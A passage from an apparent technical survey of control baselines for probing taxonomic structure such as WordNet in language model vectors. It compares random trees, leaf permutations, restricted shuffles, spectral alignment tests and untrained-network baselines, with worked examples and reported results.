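| Real tree | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.96 |
| Levels and children matched | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.96 |
| Uniform | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.38 | 0.97 |
| Recursive | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled Prüfer sequence | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2.19 | 0.96 |
| Star | 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0.78 |

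With the star as control, a probe whose only mistakes on either tree came from the ties would still show a selectivity of 0.18.

The other differences are small with seven words but grow with more words. In a uniform random tree of $N$ words, the average distance between two words grows roughly as $\sqrt{\pi N/2}$. For the 11,735 concepts that Nava and Wyart kept, that is about 135 links, whereas no two nouns in WordNet are more than about 40 links apart. A random recursive tree of the same size has a much more plausible average distance of about 16. However, only about half of its nodes are leaves, whereas well over half of WordNet's noun concepts have no children.

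The matched tree has as many pairs of concepts at distances one and two as the original taxonomy, because levels and child counts fix those numbers, but it can differ at distance three. Each child is three links from each of its parent's siblings, so the number of pairs at that distance also depends on whether concepts with many children tend to have many siblings. The shuffle destroys any such pattern. Plotting the distribution of distances for both trees is worthwhile before trusting the control.

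A researcher can also change how word pairs are sampled. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained probes to name the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words. Most pairs in a sentence meet near the top of the tree, so a few labels dominated. They therefore sampled pairs so that each of the 28 labels had a frequency halfway between its natural share and an equal share. A label that covered 60% of pairs would drop to 32%. Two random nouns in WordNet also usually meet near the root, so similar sampling by distance, in both the real and the random tree, would keep long distances from dominating the score.

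Keeping every word on its own level makes the control useless for a depth probe, because no word's depth changes. A control for a depth probe has to move words between levels.

For distance, the matched control tree shares some structure with the real tree. For example, if *plant* has the children *flower* and *bird*, and *animal* has *tree* and *fish*, the control's 21 distances have a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with those of the real tree. A probe that had recovered the real taxonomy perfectly would therefore score 0.34 on this control without having memorised any of it. Subtracting the control score then removes the part of the result that depth alone can explain. This seems right for testing whether the model represents which branch a word belongs to, but it is too strict if depth itself counts as taxonomic knowledge. For grammar, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates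 how depth, the distance between words in the sentence and the predictability of each word influence the predictions of structural probes.

This control works poorly on small trees. If *plant* and *animal* must stay on their level, the four leaves in the example can be arranged in only six ways. One is the real tree, and another swaps the two sibling pairs intact, which leaves every distance between leaves unchanged.

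### BERT on WordNet and on random trees

Limisiewicz and Mareček (preprint 2020, final version 2021) made the most direct comparison between a taxonomy and random trees. They studied BERT-large, which is now eight years old, using sentences from the English Web Treebank. This collection of grammatically annotated web sentences has 12,543 for training, 2,002 for tuning and 2,077 for testing. They used WordNet to measure the distance between pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs in the same sentence, and the depth of each noun and verb.

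The control used the same vectors with randomly generated trees. Its scores come from the training sentences, while all the other scores come from the test sentences. The table gives the best layer's Spearman correlation and the standard deviation over six runs, as reported in *Interpreting and Controlling Linguistic Features in Multilingual Language Models* (Limisiewicz, 2024).

| Probe | WordNet distance | Random distance | WordNet depth | Random depth |
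|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.816 ± 0.008 | 0.242 ± 0.005 | 0.892 ± 0.002 | 0.206 ± 0.010 |
| Orthogonal | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.220 ± 0.006 | 0.882 ± 0.002 | 0.136 ± 0.007 |

This result appears strong because the probes do far better on WordNet in new sentences than on random trees in their own training data. Limisiewicz and Mareček took this as a sign that the probes extract structure from the vectors rather than memorise it.

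### The orthogonal constraint

Limisiewicz and Mareček introduced the orthogonal probe in the same paper. It starts from the fact that any matrix $B$ is the product of a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

$$B = U D V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, and $D$ is diagonal. The final rotation $U$ has no effect on distances, so the probe can do without it. What remains is the rotation $V^\top$ and a list of stretching factors $\bar d$, which they call the scaling vector. If $v_k$ is the $k$-th column of $V$, the probe's distance is

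$$\sum_k \bar d_k^{\,2} \,\bigl(v_k^\top (h_i - h_j)\bigr)^2$$

In words: compare the two vectors along 1,024 perpendicular directions, and add up the squared differences with a separate weight for each direction. To keep $V$ orthogonal during training, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \bigl( \lVert V^\top V - I \rVert_F^2 + \lVert V V^\top - I \rVert_F^2 \bigr)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when $V$ is orthogonal.

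Replacing $B$ with a rotation and a scaling vector still lets the probe produce every distance function that $B$ can. The rotation has 523,776 degrees of freedom and the scaling vector 1,024, which add up to the 524,800 free parameters of the ordinary probe. Any reduction in memorisation must therefore come from training. Limisiewicz and Mareček observed that most of the scaling factors ended up between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-30}$, which is effectively zero. This is probably partly because the distance uses the square of each factor, so the gradient shrinks with the factor, and a factor near zero tends to stay there. Fitting a random tree takes many directions that each help a little, so losing directions should reduce the fit more for a random tree than for a structure that the model stores in a few.

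The number of surviving directions fits that account. For distance, 263 directions survive for WordNet and 399 for random trees. The gap is much wider for depth, where 19 survive for WordNet and 259 for random trees.

For taxonomy probes, the benefit is mainly in depth. Selectivity for depth rose from 0.686 with the ordinary probe to 0.746 with the orthogonal one. Selectivity for distance rose only from 0.574 to 0.583, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. Adding a penalty on the size of the scaling factors helped more, but again mainly for depth. The mildest penalty cut the random-depth score from 0.128 to 0.037, while the WordNet depth score fell only from 0.884 to 0.875. The random-distance score fell only slightly, from 0.222 to 0.208.

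### A floor under the distance score

Both probes score higher on random distance than on random depth. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that the distance probe learns some basic properties of trees, such as the rule that two neighbours of the same node are two links apart. This could help in training, because a probe that has placed *X* and *Z* one unit from *Y*, in perpendicular directions, does not have to learn the distance between *X* and *Z* separately, so it has less to memorise per tree.

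General properties of trees can't help a probe on new sentences. If words are placed in a tree at random, all pairs have the same chance of being at any given distance, so no ranking of the pairs is better than another on average, and the expected score is zero. Yet an early version of Limisiewicz and Mareček's paper reports held-out scores of 0.151 for random distances and −0.002 for random depths.

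A likelier explanation is a quirk of scoring. Suppose that the correlation for a word covers its distances to all $n$ words of the sentence, including itself. The distance from a word to itself is 0 in the tree and 0 in the probe, so one entry is always right. If the other entries are guesswork, the expected correlation, ignoring ties, is

$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

That is 0.5 for a sentence of five words and 0.06 for one of fifty. The average over all lengths from 5 to 50, the range in the experiment, is 0.146.

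Other weak probes in the experiment also score close to this number. Limisiewicz tried a probe that could rescale BERT's coordinates but not rotate them, and it scored 0.149 on random distance. With the heaviest sparsity penalty, which left 13 directions, the orthogonal probe scored 0.155. On random depth, the same two probes scored only 0.008 and 0.010. A probe with no information would therefore probably reach most of the 0.242 on random distance, and the memorised part is nearer to 0.1. If so, the ordinary probe memorised depth better than distance, and there is little left for tree properties to explain.

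The same quirk might inflate the WordNet score even more, because a sentence has fewer nouns than words. With only five nouns to compare, the floor would be 0.5. It is uncertain whether the scoring treated WordNet pairs this way. The early version of the paper reported 0.905 for WordNet distance with the ordinary probe, and the final version reported 0.816, while the other scores barely changed. The WordNet score evidently depends a good deal on how one handles the pairs, so the exact gap between 0.816 and 0.242 deserves little weight.

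The depth comparison avoids this problem but has another. WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchy, and the depth probe ranks the nouns and verbs of a sentence together. Because BERT encodes parts of speech, a probe could get a fair share of the ranking right just by separating nouns from verbs. Random trees don't control for this, because their depths are unrelated to part of speech. Shuffling depths separately among the nouns and among the verbs would control for it.

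### One tree per sentence or one tree for all words

WordNet gives *owl* the same place in every sentence, so a probe can learn that place from one sentence and use it in the next. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* doesn't describe how Limisiewicz and Mareček drew their random trees, so it's unclear whether a probe could do the same with those. The documentation in the paper's code repository lists random-structure depth and distance as available tasks but doesn't describe them either.

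Each sentence almost certainly had its own random tree, because the probe's score for random depth fell to −0.002 on held-out sentences. If one random tree had covered the whole vocabulary, common words would have kept their places in the test sentences, and whatever the probe had memorised about them would have raised that score.

In that case *dog* has no fixed place for the probe to memorise, so the probe has to recognise each occurrence from the traces that the surrounding sentence leaves in BERT's vector. It seems to have used traces of this kind. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained all their tasks together on layer 16, the random-distance probe used 262 directions. These included 50 of the 70 directions used to measure how far apart words are in the sentence, where chance would give about 18, but only 19 of the 131 used for WordNet distance, where chance would give 34.

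The control also required the probe to memorise much more than a fixed taxonomy would. If the average training sentence had 16 words, specifying its tree would take 56 yes-or-no choices, and 12,543 such trees would take about 700,000. A single tree over 5,000 words takes about 61,000, less than a tenth as many. The probe had less information for recognising what it had to recall, too, so a low score was to be expected.

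*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies Hewitt and Liang's control task to part-of-speech tagging, describes such tasks as having both structure and randomness. Structure means that a word type always gets the same answer. Trees that change with every sentence are random but lack this structure. They show that the probe cannot fit arbitrary trees, but they don't provide an estimate of how much of WordNet it could have memorized.

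Scoring the control on training data has the opposite effect. A probe normally does better on sentences it has trained on, so WordNet's training score was presumably above 0.816, and the gap between two training scores would have been wider. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but using new trees seems more serious because it changes what the probe can memorise.

The trees also differ in shape. Suppose *flower*, *bird* and *fish* are the only nouns in a sentence. Their WordNet distances are 4, 4 and 2, because the paths between them pass through concepts that don't occur in the sentence. A random tree on these three words always has the distances 1, 1 and 2. A comparable control would use a single matched random tree over all the WordNet nouns in the corpus and their ancestors, and take the distances for each sentence from it. *Owl* would then have the same wrong place in every sentence,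 and the probe would have the same opportunity to memorise that place as it has with the real one.

### Random trees since 2021

Limisiewicz and Mareček did not take their random-tree control very far. *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (2021) trained taxonomy probes on a multilingual version of BERT in nine languages, with 4,000 sentences sampled from each language's treebank. Correlations for distance ranged from 0.639 in Slovene to 0.841 in Spanish, but the spread is hard to interpret because the paper reports no random-tree scores. Each language has its own wordnet, and these wordnets differ in size and coverage, so the Slovene task may be harder because of the shape of its tree. A matched random tree for each language would help to separate the effect of tree shape from how well the embeddings encode the taxonomy.

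A search found no taxonomy probes from 2025 or 2026 that use random trees. The recent work on WordNet uses other controls. Nava and Wyart keep the tree and shuffle the vectors, *Learning to Read Out* draws random categories, and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* replaces the model's vectors with random numbers.

The closest recent example of a random-tree control is in a study of texts. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to divide each story into smaller and smaller meaningful chunks, which form a tree. The chunk sizes follow the distribution predicted by a model of random trees. This could mean that the divisions are random too, so the paper generates 100 random trees per story from the same model and counts how often they keep grammatical clauses whole. The semantic chunks keep clauses whole more often than the random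 ones do. Because the random trees match the real ones in shape, shape can't explain this difference, and using 100 trees per story prevents the result from depending on a single unusual tree.

The same design would take little compute for a taxonomy. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one distance probe in about five minutes on a single graphics card from 2017. At that speed, training a probe on one layer of BERT for each of 100 matched random trees would take a little over eight hours.

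## Permuting words over a fixed tree

A random tree with matched levels still differs from the real tree in its long distances. Leaf permutation avoids this difference by keeping the real tree and shuffling only the words at its leaves.

### How leaf permutation works

To see it at work, give each of the four lowest concepts in the example tree two children: *daisy* and *poppy* under *flower*, *oak* and *pine* under *tree*, *owl* and *robin* under *bird*, *trout* and *salmon* under *fish*. The tree now has 15 concepts, and eight of them are leaves. Leaves with the same parent are two links apart, leaves that share only *plant* or only *animal* are four apart, and leaves from opposite sides of the root are six apart. Then:

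1. Number the eight leaf positions and write down the distance between every two of them.
2. Shuffle the eight words and deal them out to the positions.
3. For any two words, look up the distance between the positions they now hold.
4. Score the vectors against these distances in the same way as against the real ones.

If *daisy* and *trout* change places, *daisy* is two links from *salmon* and six from *poppy*.

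Permuting the words only reorders the rows and columns of the distance table, which still has four pairs at distance two, eight at distance four and 16 at distance six. The tree keeps the same depth and branching. Its eight leaves still need seven dimensions for an exact fit, and a probe that orders the distances correctly but breaks all the ties still scores 0.89. Differences in tree shape therefore can't explain a difference between the real score and the control score.

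Eight words have 40,320 possible orders, but many give the same distances because swapping two sibling words or two sibling branches doesn't change them. Only 315 arrangements give distinct sets of distances, and one of these is the real arrangement. With thousands of leaves, the chance of drawing the real arrangement is negligible.

If a researcher permutes only the leaves but also scores *plant*, *bird* and the other five inner concepts, 29 of the 105 pairs keep their true distance in every permutation: the 21 pairs of inner concepts and the eight pairs of a leaf with the root. The control score therefore still reflects part of the real taxonomy. The researcher can instead score only the leaves, or also shuffle the inner concepts within each level.

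### Shuffling before or after training

A researcher can shuffle the words before training a probe, or after training it on the real tree. These are different experiments, though people sometimes call both a permutation test.

When the words are shuffled before training, the matrix $B$ has to learn the wrong positions, and its score on the training words measures how well the probe can fit an arbitrary assignment of words to a tree of exactly this shape. As long as the word vectors are affinely independent, the probe fits both the true and the shuffled assignments perfectly, so selectivity on the training words is zero.

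Shuffling the words after training keeps $B$ fixed and changes only the answers the probe is scored against. It tests whether the probe's distances match the words' real positions in the tree better than chance. The test is only useful on held-out words, because on training words it can't detect memorisation. For example, if the word vectors are all at right angles and carry no meaning, a probe trained on the eight leaves still scores 1 on the real tree and 0 on average on the permuted ones, and the whole gap comes from memorisation.

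*The Granularity Axis* (2026) tests whether a direction in a language model's vectors follows the scale of 75 social roles, grouped into five levels from micro to macro. The direction is built by contrasting 30 micro roles with 30 macro roles. One test keeps each role's position along this direction and permutes the level labels, which gives strong evidence that the roles lie in the right order. Another test permutes the labels first and rebuilds the direction from them. This gives weaker evidence for the order, probably because a direction built from any 30 roles against any other 30 will separate them to some extent.

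In the control for their probe of phrase structure, Arps and colleagues gave each pair of words its own random label before training. They note that this makes the control harder than one with a label for each word, because there are more pairs than words. Permuting the leaves doesn't add this difficulty, because the probe has one position to memorise for each word, as it does with the real tree. No published taxonomy study seems to have retrained a distance probe on permuted leaves, but doing so would be a logical extension of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

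### Shuffling only part of the tree

Shuffling words across the whole tree destroys both the broad categories and the fine ones. A model that separates plants from animals, but does not place owls closer to robins than to trout, would easily beat this baseline. Restricted permutations destroy only one of these two kinds of structure and keep the other.

Shuffling the words within each top branch tests the finer levels. This permutes the four plants among themselves and the four animals among themselves. There are three ways to sort four words into two pairs, so the two branches together have nine different arrangements.

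Moving the lowest groups as intact blocks tests the upper levels. *Daisy* stays with *poppy* and *owl* with *robin*, but the flowers may end up in the same branch as the birds. This gives three different arrangements.

The table shows how these shuffles affect the scores of three hypothetical models. One separates only plants from animals, another groups only the four lowest pairs, and the third represents the whole tree. The entries are Spearman correlations averaged over all the arrangements that each shuffle allows, assuming that a model gives equal distances wherever it makes no distinction.

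| What the vectors encode | Real tree | Whole tree shuffled | Shuffled within top branches | Lowest pairs moved as blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals only | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Lowest pairs only | 0.68 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| The whole tree | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Shuffling words across the whole tree brings every model's score to zero. The gap for the plants-and-animals model is 0.97, nearly as large as for the perfect model, so a large gap under this shuffle is not evidence that a model captures the finer levels. Shuffling words only within branches shows that the plants-and-animals model doesn't capture them, because its score stays the same.

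The within-branch shuffle lowers the score only from 1 to 0.93, even for the model with the whole tree, and such a small drop would be easy to miss in noisy data. The 16 most distant pairs dominate the correlation, and they stay at distance six however the words move within their branches. Scoring only the 12 pairs inside the branches works better. The model with the whole tree then scores 1 on the real tree and 0 on average after the shuffle, while the plants-and-animals model gives all 12 pairs the same distance and so cannot rank them.

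Eight leaves are too few for a serious test because they allow so few arrangements, which limits how small a p-value can get. With nine arrangements, the real one can score higher than at most eight others, and with three, at most two. Even a modest part of WordNet has enough leaves to avoid this.

### Restricted shuffles in published work

Studies of taxonomy have used shuffles within a branch, though not with distance probes. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) examined models that place images and text in hyperbolic space, where general concepts are supposed to have shorter vectors than specific ones, in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* They used the 100 classes of the image collection CIFAR-100 and their 20 superclasses. When they paired classes with superclasses at random, the true pairs did no better than the random ones in any released model. However, random pairing preserves any general difference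 in length between classes and superclasses, so the comparison can't detect one.

They therefore also shuffled labels within each of the 20 branches, after accounting for prompt length. One of the three models they tested this way, MERU, showed a small difference in vector length between general and specific concepts, but it remains unclear whether this adds anything to the information in the vectors' angles. The pairing test wasn't very sensitive either. It would have detected an effect of 13.5 percentage points in 80% of trials, but the largest gap in a released model was about 5 points, in the wrong direction.

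In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) compared a broad shuffle with a narrow one. They connected an image encoder to a language model through a small network and trained only that network. The training questions asked about specific things, such as whether a picture contained a parrot, and never had a hypernym as the right answer. The system could still identify a new picture of a parrot as containing a bird at a rate above chance.

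Xu and colleagues then trained the system on false names. Recognition of hypernyms fell to chance when they swapped pictures across categories, so that *cardinal* went with pictures of hummus, but survived when they swapped pictures only within a category, so that *cardinal* went with pictures of eagles. Recognition evidently depended on the pictures within a category looking alike, but not on each having the right name. They shuffled pictures rather than word vectors, and did so before training, but the same comparison would work for a probe.

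Restricted shuffles can also hold a nuisance variable constant. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) swaps category labels only among words of similar length, so length can't explain the result. *Taxonomy-aware distances between scholarly topic profiles via an exact simplex embedding* (Gubanov and Chkhartishvili, 2026) reassigns the vectors of topic descriptions within ten bands of text length, in a taxonomy of 4,516 research topics. It also compares neighbouring levels, such as topics in the same subfield with topics that share only a field, which separates fine from broad structure without a restricted shuffle. For WordNet, it would make sense to shuffle among words of similar frequency, since a probe might otherwise benefit from common words having similar vectors.

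Moving the lowest groups as blocks seems to have no precedent in published taxonomy studies. It is a logical extension of the within-branch shuffle and is probably the more informative of the two for studying the upper levels of WordNet.

### Nava and Wyart's spectral experiment

Nava and Wyart, in a paper of May 2026, make the most detailed use of shuffled words on WordNet. They predict from word counts how the vectors of a small tree should be arranged and compare the prediction with actual vectors, and they do not train a probe.

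The counts come from English Wikipedia. Nava and Wyart dropped every word that isn't a WordNet noun and recorded how often two nouns occur within 16 places of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. Let $P_{ij}$ be the resulting share of co-occurrences for words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the shares for each word alone. The co-occurrence statistic is

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

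It is 0 when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and always between −2 and 2.

On average, this number falls quickly with distance in the tree. Nava and Wyart fitted the curve

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\, d}$$

which gives 0.57 for a parent and its child, 0.17 for two siblings, and 0.001 for concepts six links apart. They checked that the decline isn't a side effect of how deep the common ancestor lies. Among pairs whose lowest common ancestor is at the same depth, more distant pairs still co-occur less.

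The prediction for a tree is a table with $f(d)$ in each cell, where $d$ is the distance between the two concepts that the cell compares. Nava and Wyart compare this table with the Gram matrix of the actual vectors, which contains the inner product of every pair of vectors. An eigenvector of such a table is a set of weights, one per concept, that multiplying by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the main directions along which the vectors are spread out.

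The symmetry of the tree determines what the patterns look like. Give the flower side of *plant* positive weights and the tree side the same weights with a minus sign. Every concept outside the plant branch is equally far from both sides, so the contributions cancel and the pattern stays inside the branch. Each fork in the tree has patterns of its own for this reason. Nava and Wyart also prove that, if similarity is positive and falls with distance, the leading pattern of a higher fork never has a smaller eigenvalue than that of a lower fork. For the 15-concept example tree, their curve gives these values:

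| Pattern | How many | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts with the same sign | 1 | 3.9 |
| Plant side against animal side | 1 | 3.4 |
| Flowers against trees, birds against fish | 2 | 2.7 each |
| Upper levels against lower levels | 1 | 2.2 |
| One leaf against its sibling | 4 | 1.8 each |

The other six patterns have eigenvalues between 1.0 and 1.7.

To test this, Nava and Wyart looked for parts of WordNet with the same shape as the example: a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren. They cut these trees out of their simplified WordNet by choosing two children at each step. Only 21 concepts have enough descendants to serve as a root. For each root, they sampled 5,000 trees, with every tree equally likely, or used all the trees if there were fewer than 5,000.

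Nava and Wyart compared two sets of vectors with the prediction. The first imitates word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text, but they calculated these vectors directly from the 2,048 largest positive eigenvalues of the $M^\star$ table for all their words. The second is Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They subtracted the average vector from this second set and then whitened it, rescaling it so that the whole vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

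The word2vec test is only partly independent, because the vectors and the prediction are computed from the same counts. It mainly checks that individual words stay reasonably close to the average curve. The test on Gemma is stronger evidence, since Gemma's training didn't use this table.

### The alignment measure and its chance line

Comparing single eigenvectors wouldn't work, because patterns with equal eigenvalues can mix. The flower–tree and bird–fish patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any combination of them is equally valid. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the space spanned by the top $k$ patterns:

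$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\, \lVert U_k^\top V_k \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of the actual Gram matrix, and the columns of $V_k$ are those of the predicted one. The formula adds up the squared inner products between the two sets and divides by $k$, so $g(k)$ is 1 when the two spaces coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If the first actual eigenvector matches the predicted same-sign pattern but the second is unrelated to the predicted plant–animal split, $g(1)$ is 1 and $g(2)$ is 0.5.

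A random $k$-dimensional space in 15 dimensions captures on average $k/15$ of any given direction, so chance alignment is $k/15$. At $k = 15$ both spaces are the whole space and $g$ is 1 whatever the vectors are. To get one number for each tree, Nava and Wyart add up the differences from the chance line:

$$\text{Alignment area} = \sum_{k=1}^{15} \left( g(k) - \frac{k}{15} \right)$$

A perfect match gives an area of 7, and random spaces give 0 on average.

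Some values of $k$ are easier to interpret than others. In the example, $k = 2$ covers the split at the root, $k = 4$ adds the two forks below it, and $k = 9$ adds the sibling pairs. At $k = 3$, the prediction includes only one of two equally strong patterns, chosen arbitrarily.

### Global and within-tree shuffles

Nava and Wyart use two shuffled-vector baselines and draw each once per sampled tree. The global shuffle exchanges vectors across the whole vocabulary of 11,735 concepts, so *owl* might get the vector for *tax*, and its neighbour in the tree the vector for *violin*. The within-tree shuffle exchanges only the tree's 15 vectors. This is the same as permuting the words over the tree, because swapping the vectors of *daisy* and *trout* has the same effect on the score as swapping their places.

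The global shuffle is fairly easy to beat. It fills the tree with the vectors of 15 unrelated words, whereas the real words share a topic, such as organisms or kinds of cognition. Vectors that were similar within a topic but had no internal order would probably beat it too. The within-tree shuffle keeps the same 15 vectors and all the similarities among them, so general relatedness can't explain why the real order does better than the shuffled one.

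The chance line is a poor substitute for the within-tree shuffle. If a model's vectors matched the prediction perfectly, $g(1)$ would be 1 before a within-tree shuffle and still about 0.76 on average after it, because the strongest pattern gives all concepts weights of the same sign, and rearranging them changes little. The chance line at $k = 1$ is 0.07, so most of the gap between it and the real score would come from the words being related at all. Nava and Wyart similarly note that components shared by all the vectors can raise the within-tree baseline, which is why they subtract the average vector.

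In the main experiment, the real vectors of both kinds lie above both baselines. Nava and Wyart publish the alignment as curves and distributions, without a table of values, so there is no exact figure for the gap. Their appendices describe several variations:

- With a power-law curve, $1.967\,(1+d)^{-2.153}$, in place of the exponential one, the real vectors still beat both shuffles.
- Trees with only seven concepts raise the number of possible roots from 21 to 144, and the alignment area is above the within-tree baseline for most of them, though not for all.
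- Gemma's unembeddings also pass without whitening, as long as the average vector is subtracted.
- Activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B pass too, but the alignment is much weaker.

The last result matters for probes because they usually read activations. Nava and Wyart gave each model a single capitalised word as input, such as "Animal", and didn't try other layers or prompts, so better choices might well give a stronger result. Still, the paper's clearest evidence is about the vectors that score the next word, and it would be wrong to assume that the inner layers have equally clear geometry.

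The 5,000 trees for each root are not independent tests, because they are drawn from the same descendants and share many words. The roots may not be independent either, since some of the 21 may lie below others. The number of independent tests is therefore much closer to 21 than to 100,000.

A model that separated only the plant side from the animal side would beat the within-tree shuffle, as it would any shuffle of the whole tree, and a model that only distinguished general words from specific ones might too. The curve for $g(k)$ gives some information about the finer splits, which come in at higher $k$, but the alignment area combines all the splits into one number. Shuffling only the leaves within each top branch would test the finer levels directly. This would take little computing time, since none of the alignment analyses took more than 30 minutes on an ordinary Apple processor.

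### Why beating a shuffle doesn't identify a mechanism

Some researchers read tree-like geometry as a sign that a language model has a special way of representing hierarchy. Kiho Park and colleagues, for instance, argue that a concept's direction should let the model change *bird* to *fish* without affecting *animal*, and they derive the geometry from this function. Nava and Wyart's word2vec-style vectors are a compressed table of word counts and have no such function, yet they outperform the same shuffles and show the same order of splits. Nava and Wyart make the same argument about the right angles between concept directions, using a baseline that replaces each parent with a random one.

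Permuting the words can't show whether taxonomic relations or co-occurrence produced the geometry, because related concepts also occur together in text. *Owl* is close to *bird* in WordNet, and the two words often appear in the same passage. Moving *owl* elsewhere in the tree separates it from both its category and the words it occurs with, so the score falls in either case.

The agreement between Gemma and the prediction doesn't prove the co-occurrence account either. Word counts enter the predicted table only through the fitted curve, and the symmetry argument works for any similarity that depends only on tree distance. A special mechanism for hierarchy could also produce vectors whose similarity falls with distance in the tree, and those vectors would split in the same order. Nava and Wyart have shown that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern without a special mechanism, but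 not that it produced the pattern in Gemma. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers such as Gemma learn.

Other work makes the extension to language models plausible. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that models trained to predict the next word learn the strongest patterns in the statistics of contexts and next words first, so broad categories emerge before fine ones. However, these statistics can't be the whole explanation. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes a controlled setting in which every input has a unique next word, so the counts contain no overlap between similar inputs, but the network still groups inputs with shared attributes early in training.

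Removing the text in which related words co-occur may not be enough to separate the two explanations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), by Nava, Wyart and others, suggests why, although it studies continuous concepts such as the calendar. The conference abstract, *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations*, mentions an experiment that removes all sentences in which two months appear together. The geometry of the months survives because it depends on many other words that vary with the season. If taxonomies work the same way, *owl* and *robin* would stay close even if they never appeared in the same sentence, as long as both continued to appear with words like *nest* and *wing*. A more practical control would compare pairs of words that co-occur equally often but lie at different distances in WordNet.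 This would again be a logical extension, and it would also have to match the pairs on how their words co-occur with other words.

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) described a tree in the prompt, with sentences of the form "P is the parent of A and B", and filled it with arbitrary, unrelated words. They then assigned the words to different places in the tree and repeated the experiment. In all 12 comparisons, two words had more similar activations when the prompt made them siblings than when it didn't. Relationships between the words in the training text can't explain this difference, because the words were the same in both cases.

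However, the prompt has its own word statistics, since it may mention siblings side by side. When David and Fomin listed siblings apart, the tendency of words at the same depth to lie close together hardly changed. Its correlation with depth went from 0.83 to 0.82 in a Gemma model and from 0.71 to 0.72 in a Qwen model. Siblings did become less close, so part of their closeness came from the order of the list. The geometry also differs from WordNet distance, because parents and their children were the pairs farthest apart, while a distance probe trained on WordNet is meant to place them closest together.

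## Untrained networks, noise and models trained on other data

Unlike the shuffles in the previous section, which rearrange a trained model's vectors, an untrained baseline takes its vectors from a network of the same design with random weights. The researcher feeds this network the same words and trains the same probe on its vectors. The network still splits words into the same pieces, gives each piece its own input vector and passes the vectors through the same kinds of layers, but it has learned nothing about which words occur together in text. If a probe does well on it, the score must come from spelling, the architecture or the probe's own training.

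### Good probes on random networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed early on that classifiers can score high even on untrained networks. They trained a small neural classifier to name each word's part of speech from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Its accuracy was 96.9% on the best trained network and 93.8% on an untrained one. With only 1% of the classifier's training data, accuracy was still 94.8% on the best trained network but fell to 74.5% at the same layer of the untrained one, below the 81.8% expected from giving every word its most common tag.

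Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained it to identify the words a few places away, and it did this better on untrained networks than on any trained one. Random weights evidently preserve the identity of the input words fairly well.

A probe can memorise a taxonomy from word identity alone, so it can score well on an untrained network if the test words also occur in the probe's training data. If the test words are new to the probe and each is a single token, the expected score is close to zero. The random input vector for *owl* is independent of the one for *robin*, so the vectors contain no evidence that the two words belong together. An untrained baseline is hardly worth running in that case.

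On the training words, replacing the model's vectors with random noise tests much the same thing as using a random tree, because in both controls the vectors are unrelated to the tree. Noise is somewhat easier to fit, though, because independent random vectors point in all directions. A trained model's vectors tend to cluster in a few directions, which gives the probe less freedom to rearrange them.

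### Why *hunting dog* lies near *dog*

WordNet contains many names of more than one word, and in these an untrained network can get taxonomic distances partly right without having memorised anything. Suppose every piece has a random vector $u$ of length 1. In thousands of dimensions, such vectors are almost at right angles to one another. If the researcher averages the pieces of a name, the squared distance between *dog* and *hunting dog* is

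$$\Bigl\lVert u_{\text{dog}} - \tfrac12\bigl(u_{\text{hunting}} + u_{\text{dog}}\bigr) \Bigr\rVert^2 = \tfrac14 \lVert u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{hunting}} \rVert^2 \approx \tfrac12$$

Two unrelated single words are about 2 apart. The same calculation for a few other pairs gives the following.

| Pair | Links in WordNet | Squared distance with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| dog, hunting dog | 1 | 0.5 |
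| hunting dog, toy dog | 2 | 0.5 |
| dog, cat | 4 | 2 |
| cat, hunting dog | 5 | 1.5 |

The Spearman correlation with WordNet is 0.74 over these four pairs, but I picked them to make the point, and other pairs would undermine it.

Chance resemblances between names make the distances fit the tree less well. For example, *hot dog* is as close to *hunting dog* as *toy dog* is. Averaging word vectors also gives longer names shorter vectors, so *hunting dog* and *coffee table* are only 1 apart, closer than *dog* and *cat*.

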